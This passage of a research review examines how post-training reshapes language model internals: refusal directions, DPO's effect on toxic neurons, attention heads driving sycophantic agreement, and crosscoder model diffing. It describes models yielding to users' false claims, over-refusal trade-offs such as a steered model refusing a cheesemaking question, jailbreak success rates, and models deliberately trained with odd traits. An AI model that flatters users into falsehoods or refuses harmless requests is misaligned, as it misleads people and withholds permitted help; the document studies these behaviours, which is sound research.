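All of these comparisons assume that each model has one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions differed and fell into groups. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to directions for refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear.

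Yet steering with any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, while other features shape the style of each kind. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that a cone of directions can control refusal.

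So a low cosine between two refusal directions is not enough to show that they belong to different mechanisms, because it also occurs within a single model. If a base model mostly says it cannot help and a tuned model declines on principle, that difference alone would yield different directions. Researchers could control for it by collecting the same kind of refusal from both models before computing the directions. Neither Du and colleagues nor Kissane and colleagues did this.

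### When the direction appears

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids the problem of comparing models tuned with different recipes. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows OLMo from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and removing its estimated refusal direction changed almost nothing. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt, and its refusal direction was already close to the final model's at every layer.

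However, removing the direction affected the SFT model much less than the later ones. Du and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama models. After they removed each model's own direction, the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests, while the Instruct model refused only 1%. In both families, the SFT model seems to refuse partly in ways that a single direction does not capture. In OLMo, at least, the later stages kept the direction and made refusal depend on it more.

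Pretraining can also affect refusal in ways that appear only after preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model trained on different data in the last part of pretraining. After SFT, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Applying the same DPO recipe to each then made their refusal rates diverge, and the version whose late pretraining included safety data refused most consistently. These are measurements of behavior, but they suggest that the base model's internals influence the effect of preference training, even when the SFT models behave similarly.

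### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did their own refusal training, which let them vary the method. They made three tuned versions of each of three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first version was trained with ordinary SFT, and the second with SFT on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was trained with ORPO, a form of preference training that adds a term to SFT to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one.

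Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions remained closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed directions on resampled prompts, the cosine was usually about 0.9, so the difference between methods is larger than the resampling noise, though not by much for SFT and ORPO in Gemma.

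The researchers then used activation patching between harmful and harmless prompts to find the layers that affect refusal. The effect peaked in late layers for every model and method. But patching the whole residual stream almost inevitably produces a late peak, because replacing the final state also replaces the answer. The peak therefore doesn't show that late layers determine whether the model refuses.

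Steering worked better in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the reasoning-trained Gemma in layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most along that direction relative to the size of the states. This lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Adding the direction in the five layers with the largest patching effects, which all come later, lowered the rate by only 5.8 points.

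Nguyen and colleagues patched individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the five layers with the largest effects in each model. The table lists the main results, with positive numbers for components that promote refusal and negative numbers for components that suppress it.

| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | Feed-forward block in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
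| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects in all components tested (+0.24 to +0.47 across SFT and ORPO) | Feed-forward blocks in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Similar effects in all components tested |
| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward blocks, promoting refusal | Feed-forward block in layer 31 (−0.36) | Feed-forward block in layer 32 (+0.48) |

These results are the most direct evidence that post-training can change which components compute refusal. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the corresponding components for the base models, but the three Llama models started from the same weights and ended up with different arrangements, so at most one of them can have kept the base model's arrangement. Some of the change is a difference in strength within the same component, since Llama's suppressing head appears under all three methods but its effect shrinks from −0.33 to −0.20 and −0.15.

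The evidence has several weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so it is unclear how much results would vary between runs of the same method. In Gemma, the ranking of components after SFT and ORPO was unstable when they resampled the prompts (rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39), which would be expected if all the components matter about equally. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the computation that determines refusal may happen at a different point in the text.

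The training data also differed, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. The two SFT versions learned from the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset for that version. The resulting models also differed greatly in how strongly they refused. On one set of attacks, the success rate against Llama was 65.5% before training, 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. Some of the differences between components may therefore come from the data or from how strongly a model refuses, rather than from the training objective.

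### Toxicity after preference training

Work on toxic language asks more specifically whether preference training removes a mechanism or routes around it. A feed-forward block consists of many neurons, and each neuron i adds a vector to the residual stream:

output = Σ m(i) v(i).

Each vector v(i) is part of the model's weights, while its activation m(i) depends on the text. Some of these vectors make insults and curses more probable. Training could erase those vectors, or leave them in place and change the activations so that the model uses them less.

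Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that applying DPO to GPT-2 left the toxic vectors in place and made small changes elsewhere in the model that bypassed them. On this account, DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The neurons' vectors hardly changed (the cosine similarity between their values before and after training was 0.99), which confirms that DPO did not erase them. They then set the activations of chosen neurons in the original models to their average values after DPO. If the toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, changing only those should reproduce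 most of it.

It did not. The table gives the drop in toxicity as a share of the drop that DPO achieved.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons whose push toward toxicity fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 117% |

Yang and colleagues divide the neurons in the last column into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. They present these groups as the explanation of how DPO works, but the grouping describes the change more than it explains it. Together the groups contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of all neurons, so it is not surprising that copying all the helpful changes and leaving out the harmful ones matches or beats DPO.

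There is better evidence that the change is spread thinly over the network. In Llama, the average neuron's activation shifted by only 0.66%, and nearly half of all neurons moved slightly toward toxicity. DPO's effect is the small difference between the shifts away from toxicity and the shifts toward it. The neurons and their vectors remain and only their activations change, so this is re-weighting on a very large scale.

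Yang and colleagues conclude that training only masks the harmful abilities of the base model, so small disturbances anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their evidence covers only part of what refusal training does, because their models continued passages of text with no user involved and could become less toxic just by using milder words. To refuse a request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful and write a different kind of reply, which may require connections that the base model lacks.

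## Agreement with the user: attention heads before and after tuning

Researchers have traced agreement with the user to individual attention heads, and one group has compared the same heads in a base model and its tuned version. This is a more direct test of whether tuning moves the computation than comparing refitted refusal directions.

A model agrees sycophantically when it accepts a user's false claim on a question it otherwise answers correctly. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from genuine agreement, where the user is right, and from sycophantic praise. Warmth is a feature of tone and is separate from agreement, since a reply can correct a user kindly or accept a false claim curtly.

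Vennemeyer and colleagues computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3 30B, a tuned model. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions at every layer. The two agreement directions almost coincided in early layers (cosine 0.99) but were nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Steering along any of the three directions mainly changed the matching behavior. However, the researchers read the model's states after it had answered. Sycophantic agreement always ends in a false answer and genuine agreement in a true one, so the separation in later layers may partly reflect whether the answer was true. Praise is also not the same as warmth, and in Claude the "loving" vector raised both warmth and agreement.

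### Three prompts for one question

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce sycophantic agreement in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They started with 2,476 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, and gave the models three versions of each.

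The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options. The opinion prompt adds a sentence in which the user names a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The third prompt has no opinion but swaps the labels of two options. If this moves the correct answer from D to B, for example, the model should answer B. Comparing the last two prompts separates the heads that process an opinion from those that find an answer.

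The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, including after swaps, and changed its answer in response to at least one false opinion. Llama changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed the other checks.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

To find the layer at which the answer appears, Chen and colleagues took the model's state at the final token of the prompt after each layer and converted it into probabilities for the answer letters, as if that layer were the last. In Llama, these probabilities stayed near chance through layer 16. After that, the probability of the right answer rose sharply with the plain prompt, while the probability of the user's answer rose sharply with the opinion prompt.

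Next, they copied the final token's state at one layer from the plain run into each of the other two runs. Let Δ be the model's score for the letter it chose in the plain run minus its score for the letter it chose in the other run. The effect of a patch is

(Δ patched − Δ unpatched) / (Δ plain − Δ unpatched),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully restored the plain run's preference. With swapped labels, the effect stayed near zero until layer 17. With an opinion, it began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

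Patching one head at a time revealed two groups of heads. The opinion heads, in layers up to 16, had strong effects only with the opinion prompt. The answer-retrieval heads, from layer 17 on, had strong effects with both prompts. Probes supported this division. In the opinion run, the opinion heads' outputs strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one, while the retrieval heads' outputs encoded whichever answer the model was about to give.

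The right answer and the user's answer compete for the same retrieval heads. When the user gives no opinion, these heads bring information from the right option to the final token. When the user gives one, the opinion heads do not compete with the retrieval heads directly, but add a signal that redirects them to the option the user named.

This signal seems to point to the answer rather than contain it. When Chen and colleagues moved a retrieval head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, as expected if the pointer works only in its own prompt. But opinion heads also affect the model's output less directly, which could explain part of the difference.

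Replacing the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run lowered the rate of sycophantic answers on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing the outputs of ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. The researchers also set heads' outputs to zero, which also removes whatever else those heads do. Zeroing a single head in Llama raised accuracy with the opinion prompt by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy with the plain prompt by at most 6 points.

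Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads stayed in the top ten when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. The overlap was the same when the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn, and when the user described it without naming it. Only four stayed when the user just asked, "Are you sure?" The model's response to this kind of pushback depends on other heads, several of which encode the original right answer and seem to suppress it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the heads most closely linked to giving in to pushback in Gemma 3 attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology.

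### A comparison without "I" and "you"

Chen and colleagues repeated the head patching on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what post-training contributes. They had to change the prompt first, because the original relies on conventions that a model learns in post-training.

The base model lacks the chat template, and it may also interpret "I" and "you" differently. The user says "I believe the answer is (B)", and the reply begins "I believe the answer is (". In a tuned model, the first "I" refers to the user and the second to the assistant. A base model might continue the text as if one person had written both sentences. That person would naturally choose B again, so the answer would show consistency rather than deference. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven models agreed with a false belief more often when the user wrote "I believe" than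 when the prompt attributed it to someone else with "they believe", by an average of 13.6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." and began the reply with "The answer is (". Both models received the same wording, but the prompts differed in format because the base model received plain text and the tuned model kept its chat template. The table gives the results for questions that were usable in both models.

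| Measure | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

For the early heads, both averages refer to the ten that are strongest in the tuned model.

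### The same heads or new ones

Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged. Seven of the top ten opinion heads are also the same in both models. Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from the 544 in Llama's early layers would share about 0.2 heads on average.

There is only weak evidence that tuning gave a new role to the other three heads in the tuned model's top ten. Changing the prompt format within the tuned model also replaced two of the ten, and the correlations between formats (0.73 to 0.86) were not much higher than the correlation between models (0.68). The evidence that tuning increased the effects of heads already involved is stronger.

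Choosing the ten heads that are strongest in the tuned model exaggerates the increase from 0.051 to 0.116, because some of them will rank high partly by chance. The slope and correlation provide a check that doesn't depend on this choice. Dividing the regression slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1.33 / 0.68, or about 2.0, for the early heads and 1.01 / 0.96, or about 1.05, for the late ones. The early heads' effects vary about twice as widely in the tuned model, so selection cannot explain the whole increase.

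The difference in format is a more serious problem. In the base model's prompt, "The answer is (B)." comes right before "The answer is (", so heads that copy repeated phrases could produce B without much help from the opinion heads. In the tuned model's prompt, template tokens separate the two sentences. The opinion heads might therefore have a smaller effect in the base model because of the prompt. Running the tuned model on the same plain text would test this.

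The measure is also relative, so an effect of 0.116 means that patching one head undoes 11.6% of the shift caused by the stated answer. A head's share could rise because post-training concentrated the signal in fewer heads, even if the stated answer influenced the model no more than before. Without pronouns, nothing marks the statement as the user's opinion, so the comparison may measure how the models respond to any answer asserted in the prompt.

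With these reservations, the results fit re-weighting better than relocation, but they do not show what change inside the network produced the re-weighting. The heads' own weights may have changed, or the heads may be reading different keys and values from the KV cache.

### Other evidence on where agreement arises

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute a much larger role to post-training. They ran the base and tuned versions of five models on identical prompts with misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion or wrong examples. Base Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the suggested one in 11 cases, while the tuned version did so in about 5,950. Base Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models also rarely switched, but base Qwen 2.5 switched more often than its tuned version. The researchers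 also looked for a direction in the base models that separated the questions on which the tuned model followed the cue from those on which it did not. Except in Qwen, this direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 with the tuned model's own direction.

Using the same prompts for base and tuned models avoids a difference in format, but these prompts were written for tuned models. Gupta and colleagues also counted a switch only if the model had answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that handles the format badly will produce few switches. For the cue closest to sycophancy, a user's suggested answer, the base models' states predicted fairly well whether the tuned model would give in. Their AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the tuned models' states and 0.54 for the base models' states without the cue.

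*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identified a different set of heads by comparing prompts with wrong and right opinions. Many of these heads also distinguish true from false statements. Zeroing them in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, whereas zeroing opinion heads lowers it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads track truth rather than the user's opinion. But their role varies between models, since zeroing them in Qwen3 8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points.

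The heads Pandey identified seem to persist when further post-training changes behavior. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights. The number of heads shared between the sycophancy and truth tasks fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72, although this count does not show that the heads are the same in both models. Pandey also found such an overlap in an untuned Qwen 2.5 model, but Qwen is a poor example of a base model because, as Gupta and colleagues note, its developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

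These results concern questions with a right answer, and agreement on opinions may work differently. Pandey found that agreement on opinions involves many of the same heads but has a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the two kinds of sycophancy have more distinct representations in tuned Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 3 12B.

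### The stage that strengthens agreement

The head comparison covers only Llama's base and final models, so it cannot show which training stage strengthened the opinion heads. Other studies have measured sycophantic behavior at every stage of open models' training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces the rise in OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy rate during DPO, from 12% to 32%, to the models that wrote the preference data. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much less sycophantic Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6%. Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyzes how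 preference training can amplify agreement and proposes a training change that would prevent it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most sycophancy was already present after SFT. Across three model families and three benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test of giving in to rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger increase in the other study. The rebuttals in this test grew more forceful over four steps, and the SFT model already gave in to them more often than not, which left less room for an increase.

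Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, distinguish how much a model yields from which questions it yields on. They followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. For each of 240 moral questions, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had the user object, and measured how much more often the model switched than after a neutral remark. Most models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, when instruction data was added. The median change from base to final model was 0.11, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

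Post-training had a much larger effect on which questions a model yielded on. In six models that shared a base model with others, Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict how strongly the final model would yield on each question. A checkpoint's answers without pressure predicted part of this. The base model's pattern of yielding across questions removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while the pattern from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%.

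This may explain the low cosines that Gupta and colleagues found, because they sorted the base models' states by the tuned models' behavior. If post-training changes which questions a model gives in to the user on, the base model's states need not separate the questions where the tuned model gives in from those where it doesn't, even if they encode the user's suggestion as well as the tuned model's states do.

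Tülu 3 8B would allow a more direct test of what each training stage changes. It starts from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, and its developers released checkpoints after SFT and DPO. Patching the same opinion heads in each checkpoint would show when their effects grow, and whether they shrink when the model becomes less sycophantic.

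## Comparing base and chat models with a shared dictionary of features

The studies of refusal and agreement began with behaviors that researchers picked in advance, so they could not reveal changes that nobody had thought to look for. Model diffing can also start without a chosen behavior. Researchers break the states of a base model and its tuned version into thousands of features, then check which features the two models share.

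A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each state of one model from a few learned features. Chen, Sun and colleagues used this tool to steer GPT-2's politeness. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to two models and called the result a crosscoder.

### One code and two decoders

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their states at the same token and the same layer. For each feature j, it computes a single activation from both states:

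f(j) = max(0, e_base(j) · h_base + e_chat(j) · h_chat + b(j)).

The vectors e and the number b are learned. Of the 73,728 features in this crosscoder, only about 100 are active at a typical token. These activations form the sparse code. The crosscoder then rebuilds the two states from the same activations, but with a separate set of vectors (a decoder) for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f(j) d_base(j) + c_base

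h_chat ≈ Σ f(j) d_chat(j) + c_chat

In the original version, training minimizes

½ error_base + ½ error_chat + μ Σ f(j) (|d_base(j)| + |d_chat(j)|).

The errors measure how far the rebuilt states are from the real ones. The last term, called an L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly, and more so if its vectors are long. A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's states should therefore end up with a vector of length near zero in the other model. Lindsey and colleagues turned this into a score:

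Δ(j) = ½ (1 + (|d_chat(j)| − |d_base(j)|) / max(|d_chat(j)|, |d_base(j)|)).

Features that score from 0 to 0.1 count as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only.

For example, a feature whose vectors have length 2 in both models scores 0.5 and is shared. If the vector has length 2 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the score is ½ (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, so the feature is chat-only. With a base length of 1, it scores 0.75 and gets no label. This last case is re-weighting, where the tuned model represents the concept twice as strongly as the base model does on the same text.

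The score doesn't measure direction. A feature with the vectors (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in the other also scores 0.5, although the vectors are 90 degrees apart. To detect a change of direction, researchers must also compute the cosine between the two vectors.

### How the penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can give a chat-only label to a concept that both models have. The label alone is therefore not enough to conclude that post-training added the concept.

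One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is always active at 1, and its vector should have length 2 in the tuned model and 0.8 in the base model. Suppose also that the training loss is the squared error plus 2 for every unit of length. Keeping the base vector would add 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the loss, while dropping it adds only 0.8² = 0.64, so training shrinks it to zero. The tuned vector shrinks only to length 1. The feature now scores 1 and looks entirely new, although the base model represents the concept at 40% of the tuned model's strength.

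The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two features, one for each model. If both features have activation f, the penalty is

f · (|d_base| + 0) + f · (0 + |d_chat|) = f · (|d_base| + |d_chat|),

exactly what a single shared feature would cost. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the shared feature. If the two models also use the concept on partly different texts, two features may even fit better than one.

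To detect these errors, the researchers took each chat-only feature's vector and computed how much they had to scale it to fit the base model's states best:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ |β f(j) d_chat(j) − h_base|²,

where the sum runs over many tokens. They did the same for the tuned model and divided the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. By applying the test separately to what the crosscoder had failed to rebuild and to what it had rebuilt, they could tell shrinkage from decoupling. In the example above, the ratio for the unexplained part is 0.8/2 = 0.4, twice the 0.2 that they allowed for a truly chat-specific feature.

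Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on vector length. It ranks all activations in a batch of text, weighted by vector length, and keeps only the top ones. Shrinking a useful vector therefore no longer reduces a penalty, and describing one concept with two features takes two places instead of one. The table compares the methods and counts a chat-only feature as false if its overall ratio exceeds 0.6.

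| Model pair | Chat-only, L1 | False, L1 | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

If the L1 crosscoder's results were accurate, post-training would have given Gemma thousands of new concepts. Some of the features it wrongly marks as new still reflect real changes. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9), and in 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. The tuned model had apparently kept the representation but used it in different situations.

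BatchTopK may make the opposite error, because shared features can displace chat-specific ones. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is favored over a chat-specific feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own limit on active features, they found more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not increase.

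The figure of 134 also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. In the same crosscoder, 301 features passed the scaling test at a strict threshold of 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 version. Post-training probably added or changed more features than those labeled chat-only, but still a small share of the dictionary.

### What the chat-only features respond to

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the features they could interpret in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma. Five concern refusal. One responds to personal questions put to the model, and two respond when the user states something false. The other seven respond to things like missing information, jokes, and requests for a summary or rewrite.

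None of the 15 example features tracks the user's mood. The feature for personal questions comes closest to emotion, but it concerns the model's own supposed feelings. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" That none of the examples represents sadness or sympathy is weak evidence that post-training added no such feature, because the researchers chose the examples from a larger set and did not sort all 134 features by topic.

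Different refusal features are active for different reasons to refuse. One was active for a question about building a bomb but not for an insult to French people, and another showed the reverse. A third became active only after the model had already refused. When the researchers steered the model with the first feature and asked how to make cheese, it said that it could not provide instructions because cheesemaking requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the second, it warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed cheesemaking anyway. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have different directions, and shows that at least some of the differences come from features that are much weaker or absent in the base model.

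To measure how much these features matter overall, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's state at layer 13 of 26, added the tuned model's vectors for selected features, and passed the result through the tuned model's remaining layers. They compared the hybrid's next-word probabilities with the tuned model's own.

For this test, they ranked 3,176 features by Δ, far more than the 134 labelled chat-only. Adding the top half removed 50% of the difference in the first few words of the reply, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. Replacing the base model's contributions with the tuned model's for every feature removed 78% of the difference in those first words, but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the tuned model's states that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild mattered at least as much as all the features together. The dictionary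 therefore describes the opening of a reply, where apologies and refusals usually appear, better than it describes the rest.

Of the 134 features, 40% were active mainly on the chat format's template tokens, and the feature that follows a refusal had 97% of its activity there. Template tokens account for much of the difference between the two models' outputs, but features active on them are harder to interpret because the base model has had little training on these tokens. Any feature that summarizes the user's request there will look chat-specific, even if the base model represents the same content on the user's own words.

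### New features and old features used in new places

A crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an existing one that the tuned model now uses in new situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. At each token, a feature has a single activation value that applies to both models. If both models have a direction for danger, but only the tuned model activates it on template tokens, one value cannot describe both. The crosscoder then needs an extra feature for the tuned model's new use, and that feature is chat-only even though the base model already had that direction.

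In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a shared or base-only feature, so the 134 are probably not plain copies of directions that the base model uses elsewhere. These features could still be moderately rotated versions of old directions or mixtures of several.

A more direct test would be to steer the base model with the chat-only vectors. Kissane and colleagues did something similar with a single refusal direction from tuned Gemma 2 9B, and it made the base model refuse more often. If base Gemma 2 2B responds in the same way to the five refusal features, its later layers could already use these directions before post-training, and post-training would have changed what activates them.

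### Crosscoders for other pairs of models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tried to overcome the bias toward shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A feature reserved for model A cannot be used to reconstruct model B's activations. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false positives.

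They used the method on models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. One of the features found only in Qwen controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one found only in Llama controls claims of American exceptionalism. Both models have been post-trained, so these differences could come from any stage of training.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared part of the dictionary using sycophancy. They first computed a direction for sycophancy in Llama without the crosscoder. They then found the shared features whose Llama vectors lay closest to that direction and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter and agree much as Llama did, so two models from different developers have matching representations of sycophancy. A tuned model that shares a feature with its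 own base model probably inherited it, but the overlap alone does not prove this, since models from different developers can also share features.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed small changes from fine-tuning on a narrow topic. Such changes barely affect the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder has little reason to represent them. In the study by Minder and colleagues, for example, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no features specific to a version of Gemma fine-tuned on medical text. Kassem and colleagues therefore added a term for the difference between the two models' states:

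|(h_tuned − h_start) − Σ f(j) (d_tuned(j) − d_start(j))|².

The sum runs only over the 80% of the dictionary set aside for differences. Both models also answered the same prompts, and each was then run on the other's answers, which gives the crosscoder more text in which the effects of fine-tuning appear.

Researchers tested the method on ten models that had been deliberately given odd traits, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to recommend risky investments. For all ten, at least one of the three highest-ranked features matched the trait and affected it when used for steering. The next-best method, a crosscoder with a designated set of shared features, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

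The perfect score is generous because it includes a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, where steering had weak and inconsistent effects except on questions about favorite animals. As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama and found no feature that stood out, but that is an easy test to pass. Comparing two models that differ only by harmless fine-tuning would better test whether the method finds meaningful differences where none exist.

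In the models trained on bad advice, Kassem and colleagues found one feature for harmful behavior and a separate one for refusal. Steering with either feature also worked in the models before this narrow training, so the new behavior seems to rely on directions the models already had. But most of the starting models were chat assistants, so the result does not show whether their base versions had the same directions.

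### Why narrow fine-tuning is a poor stand-in

Success on such test models may be weak evidence about chat tuning, because narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. The researchers ran each model and its starting version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their states at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's states while it answered ordinary requests made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

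An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. When it had access to the differences and could ask the models up to five questions, it identified at least the general topic for 91% of them. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its training error by representing baking all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lay along the average difference with the starting model's value. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic.

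Chat tuning covers thousands of topics and left few or no such traces. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat-tuned model that had also received training on a narrow topic, that topic still dominated the difference. A method can therefore succeed on these test models by finding one strong, constant shift, whereas chat tuning makes many changes that depend on the request.

Chat tuning may still add a constant shift at particular positions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training changed Claude's emotion vectors in nearly the same way on neutral and distressing prompts. They measured this at the colon before the reply, so the shift would not show up in averages over the first tokens of web text.

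### Reading what preference data teaches

Researchers can also use a dictionary before training, to predict what a set of preferences will change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the ideal result of preference training with a drift penalty. If the starting model writes answer y to prompt x with probability p₀(y | x), the best possible tuned model has

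p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where r is the reward and β the price of drifting. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward adds up scores for friendliness, formatting and caution, each of these contributes its own factor, including any that developers never meant to reward. An answer with no probability at the start stays at zero. This describes a re-weighting of the outputs only, not of the internals.

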